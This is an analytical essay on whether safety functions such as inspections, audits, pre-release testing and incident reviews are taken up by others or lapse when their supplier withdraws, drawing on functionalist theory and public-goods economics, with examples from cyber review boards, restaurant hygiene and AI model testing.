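# When one actor drops a safety function: whether others take it up or it lapses

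## What a safety function is, and what can become of it when its supplier stops

In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks. The board had not finished its inquiry into a Chinese intrusion into American telecommunications networks. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected that any new members would have to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*.

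When a body stops inspecting, auditing or testing something, another may or may not take over the work, and it is easy to guess wrong. A government may name a successor that never gets to see the evidence, and work that seems to have stopped may be continuing elsewhere. Checking requires some vocabulary, mostly for distinguishing a job from whoever does it.

### The job and its supplier

Nuclear engineers define a safety function separately from the equipment that performs it. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a safety function as a "specific purpose that must be accomplished for safety". The three fundamental safety functions for a power plant are controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the radioactive material and confining it. Cooling is the same function whichever pump moves the water, and designers usually install two or more independent systems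 for the same function so that the plant can survive the failure of any one of them.

The idea also applies to institutions. Here, a safety function is a task that reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, and its supplier is the actor that performs it at a given time. The function is defined by what it achieves, not by who performs it. "Finding out how a major intrusion happened, so that the next one is harder" is a safety function, but "running the Cyber Safety Review Board" is not, because the board can exist on paper while nobody does the work, and others can do the work after the board is gone. Unlike reactors, which have backup systems, governments seldom have a second regulator ready to take over.

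### Testing, audit and review

Pre-release testing checks a product for hazards before anyone sells or deploys it, to keep dangerous products from reaching people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) traces mandatory approval of medicines before sale to the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed over 100 people. Government agencies do some of this testing and private laboratories do much of it, often at the manufacturer's expense. For AI models, the main public testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

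External audit is the examination of an organisation's records or practices by someone outside it, ending in an opinion. It guards against errors that insiders have missed and frauds they would rather hide, and it saves investors, customers and regulators from each having to check for themselves. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares ten American schemes of third-party audit. In six, including those for company accounts and organic food labels, the audited party selects and pays a private auditor, while in the other four, which include nursing home inspections, a public agency does the work. The public often takes an audit opinion as a guarantee that there is no fraud, which is more than auditors intend it to be.

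Incident review is the investigation of a failure to find its causes and recommend changes. It comes too late for the people the failure hurt, but it can help prevent the next one. Aviation has the most settled version. Under the international rules summarised in *Accident Investigation* by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the state where an accident happens opens the inquiry. It must publish a final report, within twelve months if possible, and if it misses that date, it must publish an interim statement on every anniversary. The sole aim is to prevent similar accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal Air and Space Law, argues that the no-blame rule and the investigators' independence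 together allow them to review crucial evidence.

### Six components

"Somebody still does audits" says very little, because audits differ so much in what they consist of. Raji and colleagues sort the design of an audit under five headings: its scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (chiefly access), professional standards, and what happens after the audit. The last heading combines telling the public with making somebody act, and a body can easily do one without the other. Splitting it gives six components, which fit reviews and tests about as well as audits:

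- access to information, meaning a right or at least a practical ability to see the relevant premises, records, systems and people;
- expertise, enough to understand the evidence and to notice what is missing from it;
- independence from the party examined, which depends largely on who chooses the examiner and who pays;
- coverage, or how many of the relevant cases and hazards the examiner looks at, and how often;
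- publication of the findings, in enough detail for outsiders to use them;
- authority to compel a response, whether that means a repair, a closure or only a written answer.

There is decent evidence that some of these matter for results. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the firms under audit paid them. On access, they cite an analysis of factory-style monitoring in which the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations. The analyst attributed this to managers screening the documents and interviews beforehand. Their example for coverage is the regular US government test of facial recognition software, which for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. Although the testers had plenty of expertise and nobody had denied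 them access, they overlooked that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

It is hard to get both access and independence from one supplier. A company's own staff can see almost everything but have a stake in the answer. Outsiders may have no stake, but in AI they often see too little to judge the risk, as Brundage and colleagues observe. A change of supplier frequently means gaining one and losing the other.

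### A restaurant inspection, taken apart

Local councils enforce food hygiene law in England's restaurants, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Food safety inspections and enforcement*. *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* give an authorised officer of a food authority the right to enter premises at all reasonable hours. In the London borough of Ealing, qualified officers generally arrive without notice, and refusing them entry is a criminal offence, according to Ealing Council's *Food hygiene inspections*. The Food Standards Agency's draft code for England addresses independence in a section on avoiding conflicts of interest.

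Inspectors visit riskier food businesses more often. Neath Port Talbot Council's *Food hygiene inspections*, which describes the similar system in Wales, gives the example of a nursing home, which is inspected more often than a newsagent that sells only confectionery. Inspectors also have considerable enforcement powers. Haringey Council's *During a food business inspection* lists improvement notices, seizure of food, recommendations to prosecute and, where there is an imminent risk to health, emergency prohibition.

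If a council stopped inspecting and a food delivery company hired the council's former officers to inspect the restaurants on its app, expertise would stay the same. Access would shrink to whatever the restaurants had agreed to in their contracts, because the statutory right of entry belongs to officers of a food authority. Independence would suffer if the company earned a commission on every meal. The nursing home would no longer be inspected, because it does not sell through the app. Publication might well improve, with a grade next to every menu. Authority would be weaker, because the company could remove a restaurant from the app but could not stop it from serving walk-in customers. Asking only whether restaurant inspections were still taking place would miss all these changes.

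The same unevenness exists inside a single council. Norwich City Council's *Food Safety Officers Delegated Powers* (2026) lists in a table what each group of officers may do. Officers in all eight columns have the power of entry, but those in two columns cannot serve emergency prohibition notices. If only the officers in those two columns stayed on, Norwich would still have inspectors, but none could serve that notice on a dangerous kitchen.

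### How suppliers withdraw

A withdrawal occurs when a supplier ends, suspends, narrows or delegates a function it performed. Abolition is the easiest kind to notice, because a government repeals the law behind a body, normally after a debate and with a known date. The UK did this with the Audit Commission, which oversaw the audit of English councils.

When a safety function is suspended, its legal basis remains. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* describes how the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, lost its quorum when President Trump fired its Democratic members early in 2025. The board still existed, and its staff or the one remaining member could issue a report on a project opened before the firings, but the board itself could not. The Cyber Safety Review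 Board is another example. Jeff Greene, a former member, points out in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) that the administration dismissed the board's members but kept the order that created it.

Loss of staff or money can have the same effect without any formal decision about the function. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The agency kept its name and legal duties but largely stopped supporting state and local election officials, and a former official conceded that with hundreds fewer people it was "undoubtedly doing less". It has since begun to rehire, with more than 200 people added and over 400 more expected, so any account of who performs its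 functions should state the date it describes.

Secrecy is harder to classify, because the work may go on in full. A tester who stops publishing has withdrawn one component of the function, but outsiders can then no longer tell whether the rest continues. Outside testing of AI models already has some of this problem. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, public reporting was sparse and inconsistent, with methods often left out and some evaluators never named. If one of those evaluators quietly halved its tests, it is not obvious how outsiders would find out.

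Finally, a supplier can delegate the function to the party it is supposed to examine. Delegation itself is ordinary. ICAO's rules let the state where an aircraft crashed pass all or part of the investigation to another state or to a regional body, and a small country with no investigators of its own may get a better inquiry that way. Delegation becomes dangerous when the delegate has an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of excessive self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Under this kind of delegation, certificates are still issued and may look much as they did before.

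### Four outcomes

Re-supply means that another actor performs the function after the withdrawal and because of it. A university group that was already studying cyberattacks and continues to do so has not replaced a review board, however useful its papers are, because the withdrawal did not prompt its work.

Full re-supply means that the successor has all six components at roughly the strength the old supplier had. Partial re-supply means that it has only some of them, as with the delivery company and its former council officers. Re-supply in name only means that a successor holds the title or produces the document, but there is no protective effect. A lapse means that no actor performs the function.

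People will argue about whether a case is partial re-supply or re-supply in name only. A better test than counting components is whether those that remain, taken together, still make harm less likely. An inspector who cannot publish can still get a kitchen cleaned, but one who cannot get into the kitchen is of little use, even if he is qualified and has the power to issue notices.

Raji and colleagues describe the kind of audit that comes closest to failing this test. The party under audit selects and pays the auditor and decides the scope and the access, and little has to happen afterwards. Such an audit, they write, "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", in which a company checks itself. Their example is HireVue, a seller of automated hiring tools, which commissioned an audit from a consultancy, controlled its scope, handled the publicity and required anyone who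 wanted to read the results to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The consultants may have found and fixed real faults, but a job applicant had no way of knowing whether they had, and a regulator who counted the audit as outside oversight would have been relying on HireVue's own account.

### When nothing is lost

A withdrawal needs no remedy if the supplier was duplicating work that others already do well, because the function continues without it. Greene, who helped to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, thinks the board should stay out of any incident that companies, other agencies or foreign partners are already giving enough attention, unless it can investigate something they cannot.

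A function may also have done no good, in which case its lapse does no harm. This is hard to establish, even for something as well studied as restaurant hygiene. In 1998 Los Angeles County, which already inspected restaurants, began requiring them to display a grade card in the window. Leslie and Jin (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. The fall in admissions became a standard argument for disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the effect with more hospital data and new figures on illnesses that doctors must report, and could not confirm that fall.

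If the later result is right, Los Angeles could take down the cards without sending more people to hospital. That would not show that the county could dismiss its inspectors, whose work the cards only publicized. Deciding whether a duplicate can be dropped requires similar care. A reactor's second cooling system is redundant while the first one works, but designers include it in case the first one fails. Likewise, losing a duplicate reviewer does no harm as long as the remaining one keeps working.

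## Whether a needed function must find a new supplier: functional substitution theory and its critics

"Functional substitution theory" is a label for a family of claims with no single founding text. They share the idea that when a society needs a task done and its supplier stops, another supplier will come forward. In the strongest version, a successor must appear because the society could not continue without one. Weaker versions hold only that a successor can appear, or that one will under particular conditions. The debate took place mostly in anthropology, sociology and the philosophy of science, and its stock examples are magic, marriage and the vertebrate heart. It rarely dealt with inspectors or auditors, but the same reasoning applies to them.

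Jackson (2002) notes in *Functional explanation in economics* that anyone trying to understand an institution is tempted to look for its function, because an institution without one should, it seems, have disappeared. It is easy to move from this to the converse, that a function worth having will not go without an institution for long, which would reassure a minister who has just closed an inspectorate.

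### From indispensable institutions to alternatives

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, one of the first functionalists in social science, explained institutions by the needs of individuals. He described magic as a remedy for mental conflicts and said that myth performed an "indispensable function" by strengthening the traditions on which a culture depends. The encyclopedia entry *Functionalism in Sociology* criticizes these claims as vague and says Malinowski left it unclear what "indispensable" applied to.

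The uncertainty matters because the two obvious readings lead to opposite forecasts. If a society needs a particular institution, abolishing it leaves its work permanently undone, since no successor can do it. If the society needs only the task, whoever performs it, then a society that survives the abolition must have found another way to get it done.

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, rejected the idea that any particular institution is irreplaceable. Elwell's *Merton on Structural Functionalism* quotes him calling it a major theorem that the same function may be "diversely fulfilled by alternative items". Merton made looking for these functional alternatives a routine step in describing any social pattern. For example, Americans choose their spouses by romantic love, but in other societies parents choose, or families marry for economic alliance.

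Indispensability was one of three postulates that Merton threw out. Araújo and Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, set out all three:

- Functional unity: the parts of a society fit together closely, so that what serves one part serves the whole. Merton thought that research had to establish how well the parts fit in each case. An institution may serve some groups and not others, so its closure may injure restaurant customers and suit restaurant owners.
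- Functional universality: every established practice does something vital. Merton assumed only, and provisionally, that lasting practices do more good than harm on balance, and he used the word "dysfunction" for consequences that make a system less well adjusted.
- Indispensability: nothing else could do what a given part does.

Merton's theorem allows that a substitute *may* fulfil a function, but it does not imply that one will appear or that it will do the whole job. Guala and Hindriks (2020), in *Institutions and Functions*, define a type of institution by the problems it solves, and treat any actual institution as one solution among several. Marriage, for example, deals with problems that include raising children, inheritance and mutual economic help, and a society's version may deal with two problems out of three and still count as marriage. Partial re-supply is much the same, in that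 the successor belongs to the right type but leaves some of the problems unsolved.

Guala and Hindriks want to limit this flexibility. Their example is the emperor Caligula, who according to Suetonius appointed his horse a priest and promised to make it a consul, a clear case of re-supply in name only. They base the limit on the fact that functions come in packages for practical reasons. Money, for example, has to hold its value for a while before anyone will accept it in exchange. Similarly, an actor needs access before it can perform a safety function.

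### What follows from a need, and what does not

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, examined the logic of such reasoning in a 1959 essay, *The Logic of Functional Analysis*. He wanted to know whether one can deduce that an item is present from the fact that a system needs what the item does. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, reproduces the argument, which has four steps:

1. At a certain time, system *s* functions adequately in a setting of a certain kind.
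2. In that setting, *s* functions adequately only if condition *n* holds.
3. If item *i* were present in *s*, condition *n* would hold.
4. Therefore *i* is present in *s* at that time.

Applied to aviation, the argument would be that air travel works adequately, and can do so only if somebody finds out why aircraft crash. A national investigation board would find that out, so such a board exists. The conclusion does not follow, because investigators from another country or the manufacturer's own engineers might be finding it out instead. Cummins makes the same point about the heart. Surgeons have put artificial pumps into living bodies, so the circulation of the blood does not prove that a heart is present.

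The argument Hempel examined has true premises, but they do not support its conclusion. Changing the third step to "condition *n* would hold *only* if item *i* were present" makes the argument valid, but the new premise is usually false because it denies that *i* has alternatives.

A weaker conclusion does follow. In Cummins' words, "one can deduce circulators from circulation". Write *W* for "the system works adequately", and let *i₁, i₂, …, iₖ* be all the items that could secure condition *n*. Then:

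- *W* implies *n*;
- *n* implies that at least one of *i₁, i₂, …, iₖ* is present;
- so *W* implies that at least one of *i₁, i₂, …, iₖ* is present.

Suppose that *i₁* was the only supplier and has withdrawn. Either one of the others has taken its place or the system no longer works adequately, and we cannot tell which by logic alone. Anyone who argues that a successor must exist because the task is essential has assumed *W*, which the withdrawal put in doubt.

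It is harder to tell whether *W* is true of a society than of an animal. A vertebrate whose blood stops circulating dies within minutes, but Jackson doubts that societies suffer a comparable sudden "institutional death". A country can go on for decades with less reliable accounts or more food poisoning, and people will disagree about whether that is adequate. Redundancy adds another difficulty. Cummins points out that removing waste from the blood is the function of his left kidney, although he would manage without it as long as the right one worked. Similarly, if a withdrawal does no damage, a second supplier may have been doing the job all along, or the country may have been lucky.

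Cummins explains how people soundly infer from a function that the thing performing it exists, starting from an observed effect. Biologists who see photosynthesis in a plant infer that the plant contains chlorophyll, because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of what they see. By analogy, if detailed and accurate explanations of cyberattacks keep appearing after a review board has closed, it is reasonable to infer that somebody is investigating. The country's need for such explanations is not evidence that it is getting them, though an investigator can still use the need to decide where to look. The book *What Functions Explain* gives the example of a biologist who starts from energy conversion and searches the cell for a structure that does it, and describes this use of functional analysis as uncontroversial.

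Hempel pointed out that predicting a successor requires a further premise, the hypothesis that the system regulates itself, so that within stated limits it responds to an unmet need by developing something that meets it. This hypothesis is empirical and can turn out false. Talcott Parsons, the leading American functionalist of the 1950s, came close to taking it for granted. He compared a society to a warm-blooded animal, which responds to a fall in outside temperature by conserving or producing heat. Critics replied that a society has neither an organism's clear boundary nor its built-in drive to survive.

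The hypothesis can be tested without any view about organisms. Araújo and Ochoa describe two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the capacity to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the capacity to reach the same goal by other means. A heating system with a thermostat has persistence because it restores the set temperature after someone opens a window. It has plasticity only if it can switch to a second source of heat when the boiler fails. Re-supply requires plasticity, so to claim it for restaurant oversight, one would want evidence that hygiene recovered by some other route when inspection stopped in the past.

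### Who closes the loop

Jon Elster, a social theorist, pressed the demand for a mechanism furthest. Functionalists, he argued in 1983, typically show that an institution has a benefit and then offer the benefit as the reason the institution exists, without showing how the one produces the other. According to Elster, the effect *F* of an institution *X* on a group *Z* explains *X* only if five conditions hold:

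1. *F* is an effect of *X*.
2. *F* benefits *Z*.
3. The people who produce *X* do not intend *F*.
4. The members of *Z* do not recognise *F*, or at least do not recognise that *X* causes it.
5. *F* keeps *X* going through a feedback loop that passes through *Z*.

Elster thinks most functional explanations fail the fifth condition because their proponents assume the loop without demonstrating it. Araújo and Ochoa accept that criticism but call it an enormous mistake to insist on the third and fourth conditions. People rarely fail so completely to see what their own institutions do, and a benefit that nobody intends or recognises is easy to allege and hard to refute. For safety functions, these two conditions would rule out nearly every case of interest, such as a laboratory that knowingly takes over product testing from a government agency.

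Elster was writing about why existing institutions last. When a supplier has gone, there is no institution to sustain, so the loop has to start from the gap. The gap causes harm or visible danger, somebody notices, and somebody with the means to act restores the function. To show that such a loop exists, a researcher has to identify who notices the gap, who suffers from it and who can act on it, and then show that these are the same people or that information and pressure pass between them.

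If a council stops collecting household rubbish, every resident notices within a fortnight. Residents also live with the smell, and they can complain, vote or pay a contractor, so somebody will almost certainly get the rubbish collected. If the council stops inspecting restaurant kitchens, the first to notice are the restaurant owners, some of whom will welcome the change. Diners bear the harm, but someone who falls ill can rarely say which meal was responsible. The national government could order inspections to resume, but it may rely on the council to report how many have taken place. Very little information passes between those who notice the lapse, those it harms and those who could reverse it. Even when that information does get through, the function still lapses if the people able to act lack a sufficient reason to do so. Economists' models of incentives try to establish whether they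 have one.

Several kinds of process could close a loop. Olsen (2009) distinguishes accounts in which competition selects the institutions that survive from those in which people choose their institutions deliberately. Jackson describes a mixed case, in which people stumble on a useful arrangement, later recognise what it does and keep it for that reason. Deliberate replacement can be quick, but it depends on someone recognising the gap. Competition can work without that recognition if there are competitors. Araújo and Ochoa observe that selection can explain why one variant outlasts others but not how any of them came to exist. If a country's only accident investigation board closes, there is nothing to select from until somebody tries to do the job in another way.

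Competition may also reward procedures that don't work. Araújo and Ochoa note that organisations often adopt procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, and that this appearance helps them win grants, contracts and recruits whether or not the procedures work. A certification scheme that reassures customers can therefore spread without making anyone safer.

### What a successor does, and why it is there

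Araújo and Ochoa base their account on a distinction philosophers already use between role functions and proper functions. A thing's role function is what it currently contributes to some larger system or goal, and it explains how the system works. A proper function explains why the thing is there. Claiming that an effect is a thing's proper function means claiming that the thing exists, or has lasted, because of that effect, and supporting the claim with a history of selection or reinforcement. If someone tightens a loose screw with a knife, turning screws is the knife's role function at that moment, but it isn't the knife's proper function because nobody makes knives for that purpose.

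Suppose that after a government review board closes, an insurer starts investigating cyberattacks to price its policies, and publishes what it finds. Its reports may do much of what the board's did, in which case the insurer has the role function. If the insurer began because the board's reports had stopped, that is re-supply, and the evidence will be in the dates and the insurer's decisions. Neither fact shows that the investigations continue because they prevent attacks. If the insurer finds a cheaper way to set its prices, it may end the investigations, however useful they are to everyone else.

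Purposes on paper are a poor guide to either kind of function. Cummins notes that a designed object exists, at most, because its designer believed it would perform a function. A founding statute is likewise evidence of what legislators expected. Some objects, such as amulets against ghosts, cannot do what their makers intend, and philosophers call the intended effect a phantom function. People may keep making amulets for other reasons, sometimes knowing that they do not work. An audit without access to the accounts is similar if clients keep buying it for the certificate.

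A practice can also have effects beyond its stated purpose. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) separates the motives behind a practice from its consequences, since the two vary independently. Hopi rain ceremonies do not bring rain, but they may strengthen the group by gathering its scattered members. Merton called intended, recognised effects manifest functions and unintended, unrecognised ones latent functions. A food inspector who visits a new café may teach the owner how to store raw meat, though the inspector's job description mentions only enforcement. A successor that works from the job description will leave out the teaching, and people may take years to work out what is missing.

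### How a gap can stay open

The same loop can also explain why a function lapses, because the loop can break at several points. Safety functions are unusually vulnerable at most of them.

Many of the harms are rare. Suppose a check halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is then about 10 percent with the check and 18 percent without it. Dropping the check nearly doubles the risk over the decade, but there is still about an 82 percent chance that no disaster will occur. Ten years without one will look like proof that the check was unnecessary or that someone else has taken it over. If a disaster does occur, it might have occurred even with the check in place.

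Delay has a similar effect. A fault in an audit may surface years later, when the people who cut the audit have moved on and several other things have changed. By then, linking the harm to the withdrawal takes research and perhaps an incident review, a function that may itself have lapsed.

The people who bear the harm may also be scattered. If ten thousand customers each lose a little, each has scarcely any reason to find out why, and they have no easy way to act together. The firms that a supplier used to examine are few and well informed, so they are best placed to notice that nobody is checking, but they may gain from the lapse. Merton's rejection of functional unity matters in practice here, because the whole society doesn't share the loss. If it did, those who noticed the loss first would have reason to repair it.

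Finally, outsiders may be unable to tell that the check has stopped, particularly if it was delegated or the supplier never published its methods. An institution can also outlast its usefulness. Araújo and Ochoa compare such cases to the human appendix, which may survive by inertia after the selection process behind its function has disappeared. An office that still has staff deters potential successors more than a closed one would.

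A lapse is still not inevitable. When harm is frequent and visible and falls on people who can act together, the feedback loop is intact, and it is sensible to expect, as functionalists do, that another actor will take up the function.

### Substitutes where the state is weak

Political scientists have studied many such cases in countries where governments cannot enforce their own rules. Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky, in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (2004), sort informal institutions by whether the formal institutions around them are effective and whether the informal rules lead to outcomes compatible with the formal ones. An informal institution is a substitute only when the formal institutions are ineffective and the people involved want roughly what the formal rules were meant to achieve. If they want something incompatible, the result is a competing institution,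 such as patronage or corruption. A gap in enforcement can therefore lead to a new institution that makes matters worse.

One of their examples of substitution is from northern Peru, where in the late 1970s villagers with little access to police or courts formed patrols, the *rondas campesinas*, and settled disputes in their own assemblies. Their main grievance was cattle theft. Elster's loop is very short in this case, because a family that loses a cow knows it the next morning, feels the loss at once and has neighbours with the same problem who can patrol at night.

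Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse set a different condition in *Governance without a State* (2010). In countries with strong governments, companies often regulate themselves because they expect legislation if they do not. Political scientists call this background threat the shadow of hierarchy. Weak states need private governance more, but they cannot make the threat, so Börzel and Risse look for functional equivalents to it. The pressure may come from foreign governments and international organisations, or from the prospect of anarchy, when companies see that nobody else will provide something their business depends on.

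Helmke and Levitsky's condition concerns what potential suppliers want, while Börzel and Risse's concerns what pushes them to supply the function. A trade association that wants safe products might still do little without pressure, and one without that aim might test thoroughly under a credible threat of regulation. A capable state that gives up a safety function can maintain this threat by announcing that it will return if private testing proves inadequate. If it withdraws the threat too, private suppliers have less reason to step in than before, even though more now depends on them.

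Studies of successful substitutes cannot show how often substitution happens, because researchers are less likely to study a village that never formed a patrol. Helmke and Levitsky are wary of functionalism for a reason close to Elster's. They argue that explaining an informal institution requires identifying the actors behind it and their interests, tracing how those actors created the rules, and showing how other people came to know and expect them.

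## How to work out who has reason to step in

Identifying the actors and their interests helps with forecasting as well as explanation. An analyst who hears that a supplier is about to withdraw can list the actors that might replace it and judge which of them is likely to do so.

Suppose a government closes the laboratory that crash-tests children's car seats before they go on sale. There are four questions to ask about each possible successor:

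1. Does it gain? The function has to be worth more to this particular candidate than it costs. Benefits to the public count only if some of them reach the candidate, as money, votes or reputation.
2. Can it pay? A parents' charity may care a great deal about car seats and still be unable to afford a crash rig.
3. Can it get access to the product, site, records or people it would need to examine?
4. May it lawfully act, and can it make anyone respond to what it finds?

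The usual answers differ a good deal between candidates.

| Candidate | What it might gain | Money | Access | Legal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another regulator | Fewer harms in its own field | A budget with other calls on it | Good within its remit | Strong, but only within its remit |
| Local or state government | Safer residents | Often a small tax base | Good for local premises, poor for distant firms | National law may override it |
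| Foreign government | Safer consumers at home | Often ample | Can demand it as a condition of entry to its market | Little outside its territory |
| Rival firm | Sales, if it exposes a fault | Often ample | Whatever anyone can buy | Can publish, at the risk of a lawsuit |
| Insurer | Fewer claims | Premiums | Can require it before issuing a policy | Contract only |
| Investor | Fewer losses | Often ample | Can ask before investing | Contract, and votes if it owns shares |
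| Charity | Progress on its mission | Donations, often short-term | By invitation | Can publish and campaign |
| Journalist | Readers and reputation | Limited | Leaks and public records | Can publish |
| Litigant | Damages | Often a share of the award | Court-ordered disclosure, after suing | Only where the law allows a suit |
| The examined firm | Fewer recalls and lawsuits | Often ample | Complete | Can fix its own product |

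The facts of a case can overturn these starting points. Access to car seats is easy because anyone can buy one in a shop, so a well-funded consumer magazine could do much of the laboratory's work, although only after the seats had gone on sale. It could not investigate an airliner crash in the same way, because it could not buy the wreckage.

### When others make up a cut in full

Published crash-test results are what economists call a public good, because people who paid nothing towards them can use them as well as those who did. A standard model of how much of such a good people will supply voluntarily predicts that, under some conditions, others will fully replace what one contributor stops providing.

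Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, considered people who divide their incomes between private purchases and a public good, each taking the others' contributions as given. He showed that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply of the good unchanged, because each changes their contribution by the full amount they gained or lost. They do so because a contributor's private spending depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up everyone's budgets therefore gives an equation for that total in which only their combined income appears.

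*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised the result and extended it to goods that a government also supplies. As *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) summarises it, if a government taxes the contributors a fixed sum and spends it on the same good, they cut their own contributions by the full amount. Economists call this crowding out. The result also implies that if the government stops supplying the good and refunds the tax, private contributors will replace every dollar.

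Whether others would step in depends on where they start. In a simple example, three towns on the same river each have £10 million to divide between monitoring the water for pollution and everything else. Each town values its situation at *x* × *G*, where *x* is what it keeps for other purposes and *G* is total spending on monitoring, both in £ millions. A town will therefore contribute more as long as *x* is larger than *G*, and stop when the two are equal. The national government also pays for monitoring, using an equal tax on each town.

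| National spending (£m) | Tax per town (£m) | Each town's own contribution (£m) | Total monitoring (£m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

If the government ends a £3 million programme and refunds the tax, each town contributes £1 million more and total monitoring stays the same. If the government instead cuts a £12 million programme to £9 million, the towns contribute nothing, because there is still more monitoring than they would have paid for themselves. Ending the £12 million programme altogether reduces the total to £7.5 million, so the towns replace about five-eighths of it.

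One-for-one replacement requires all of the following:

- Everyone who receives a refund was already contributing, and still is afterwards. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that non-contributors who gain or lose income change their private spending, which breaks the result.
- The savings go to the contributors. If the government in the example ended its £3 million programme but kept the tax for something else, monitoring would fall to £6.75 million, and the towns would make up only three-quarters of the cut.
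- Contributors care about the total and not about who supplies it, and their money buys the same thing as the government's.
- Contributors know enough about one another. Barbieri and Malueg show that when some of the relevant information is private, crowding out can be one for one, smaller or larger.

Safety functions often fail the requirement that others were already contributing. *A taxonomy of public provision* argues that when a government supplies a public good, it supplies enough to drive out private provision completely. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley 1996) shows that once someone contributes nothing, further increases by others keep that contribution at zero. A cut may therefore have to be deep before anyone responds. If an agency shrinks by a tenth each year, several years might pass before anyone takes over its work, even though each cut reduces protection. Fixed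 costs make this worse because a small contribution can't pay for, say, a crash-test laboratory.

Even people who already contribute respond less than the model predicts. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put students in groups of three and gave each student seven tokens, some of which they could put into a shared fund. He chose the payoffs so that self-interested players would contribute three tokens each. In some groups he made the first two tokens compulsory, like a tax. The model predicts that this would not change the total, but students in these groups contributed an average of 0.57 tokens more, including the tax, so they offset only 71.5 percent of it.

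Estimates from real charities are much lower. Andreoni cites three studies that put crowding out at about 5, 13 and 28 percent, and IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of it. *Government support and charitable donations*, a review of earlier research, reports a negative correlation between government support and private giving in about two-thirds of estimates. If the effect is equally strong in reverse, which is a large assumption, Andreoni's three estimates imply donors would replace 5 to 28 cents of each dollar a government withdrew.

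People may value the act of giving as well as its result, which Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, calls a "warm glow". Someone who gives mainly for that reason has less reason to give more when the government gives less. A charity with a long record in a field will therefore not necessarily expand to fill a gap there.

### Why more candidates can mean a likelier lapse

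Many safety functions need only one actor to take them over. If several insurers cover victims of the same cyberattack, one thorough investigation would help them all, but each would prefer another insurer to pay for it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road, which every driver assumes somebody else has reported.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this situation as a game. *N* candidates decide whether to act, at the same time and without consulting one another. If at least one acts, every candidate receives a benefit *b*; otherwise, they all receive nothing. Anyone who acts incurs a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

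No single choice is best in all circumstances. A candidate should act if the others will not, and stay out if one of them will. When the candidates are alike and cannot coordinate, the natural solution is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all of them act with the same probability and none could do better by changing it. Call the probability that a given candidate stays out *q*. Then:

1. A candidate that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain.
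2. A candidate that stays out gets *b* unless all *N* − 1 others also stay out, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). On average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)).
3. Candidates leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same, so *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). This simplifies to *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, or *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).
4. The function lapses if all *N* stay out. The probability of that is *q*^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

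If acting costs a quarter of what it is worth to each candidate, so that *c*/*b* = 0.25, the results are:

| Candidates | Chance that a given candidate acts | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Adding candidates raises the chance of a lapse, which approaches 25 percent as the number grows. As step 3 shows, the chance that all the others stay out must equal *c*/*b* for any one candidate, who would otherwise have a clear reason to act or to stay out. When candidates are added, each becomes less likely to act, by just enough to keep that chance at *c*/*b*. The one candidate not counted among the others is also less likely to act, so the overall chance of a lapse rises.

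Candidates gain nothing by free riding, because each expects *b* − *c* on average, the same as it would have got by doing the job itself.

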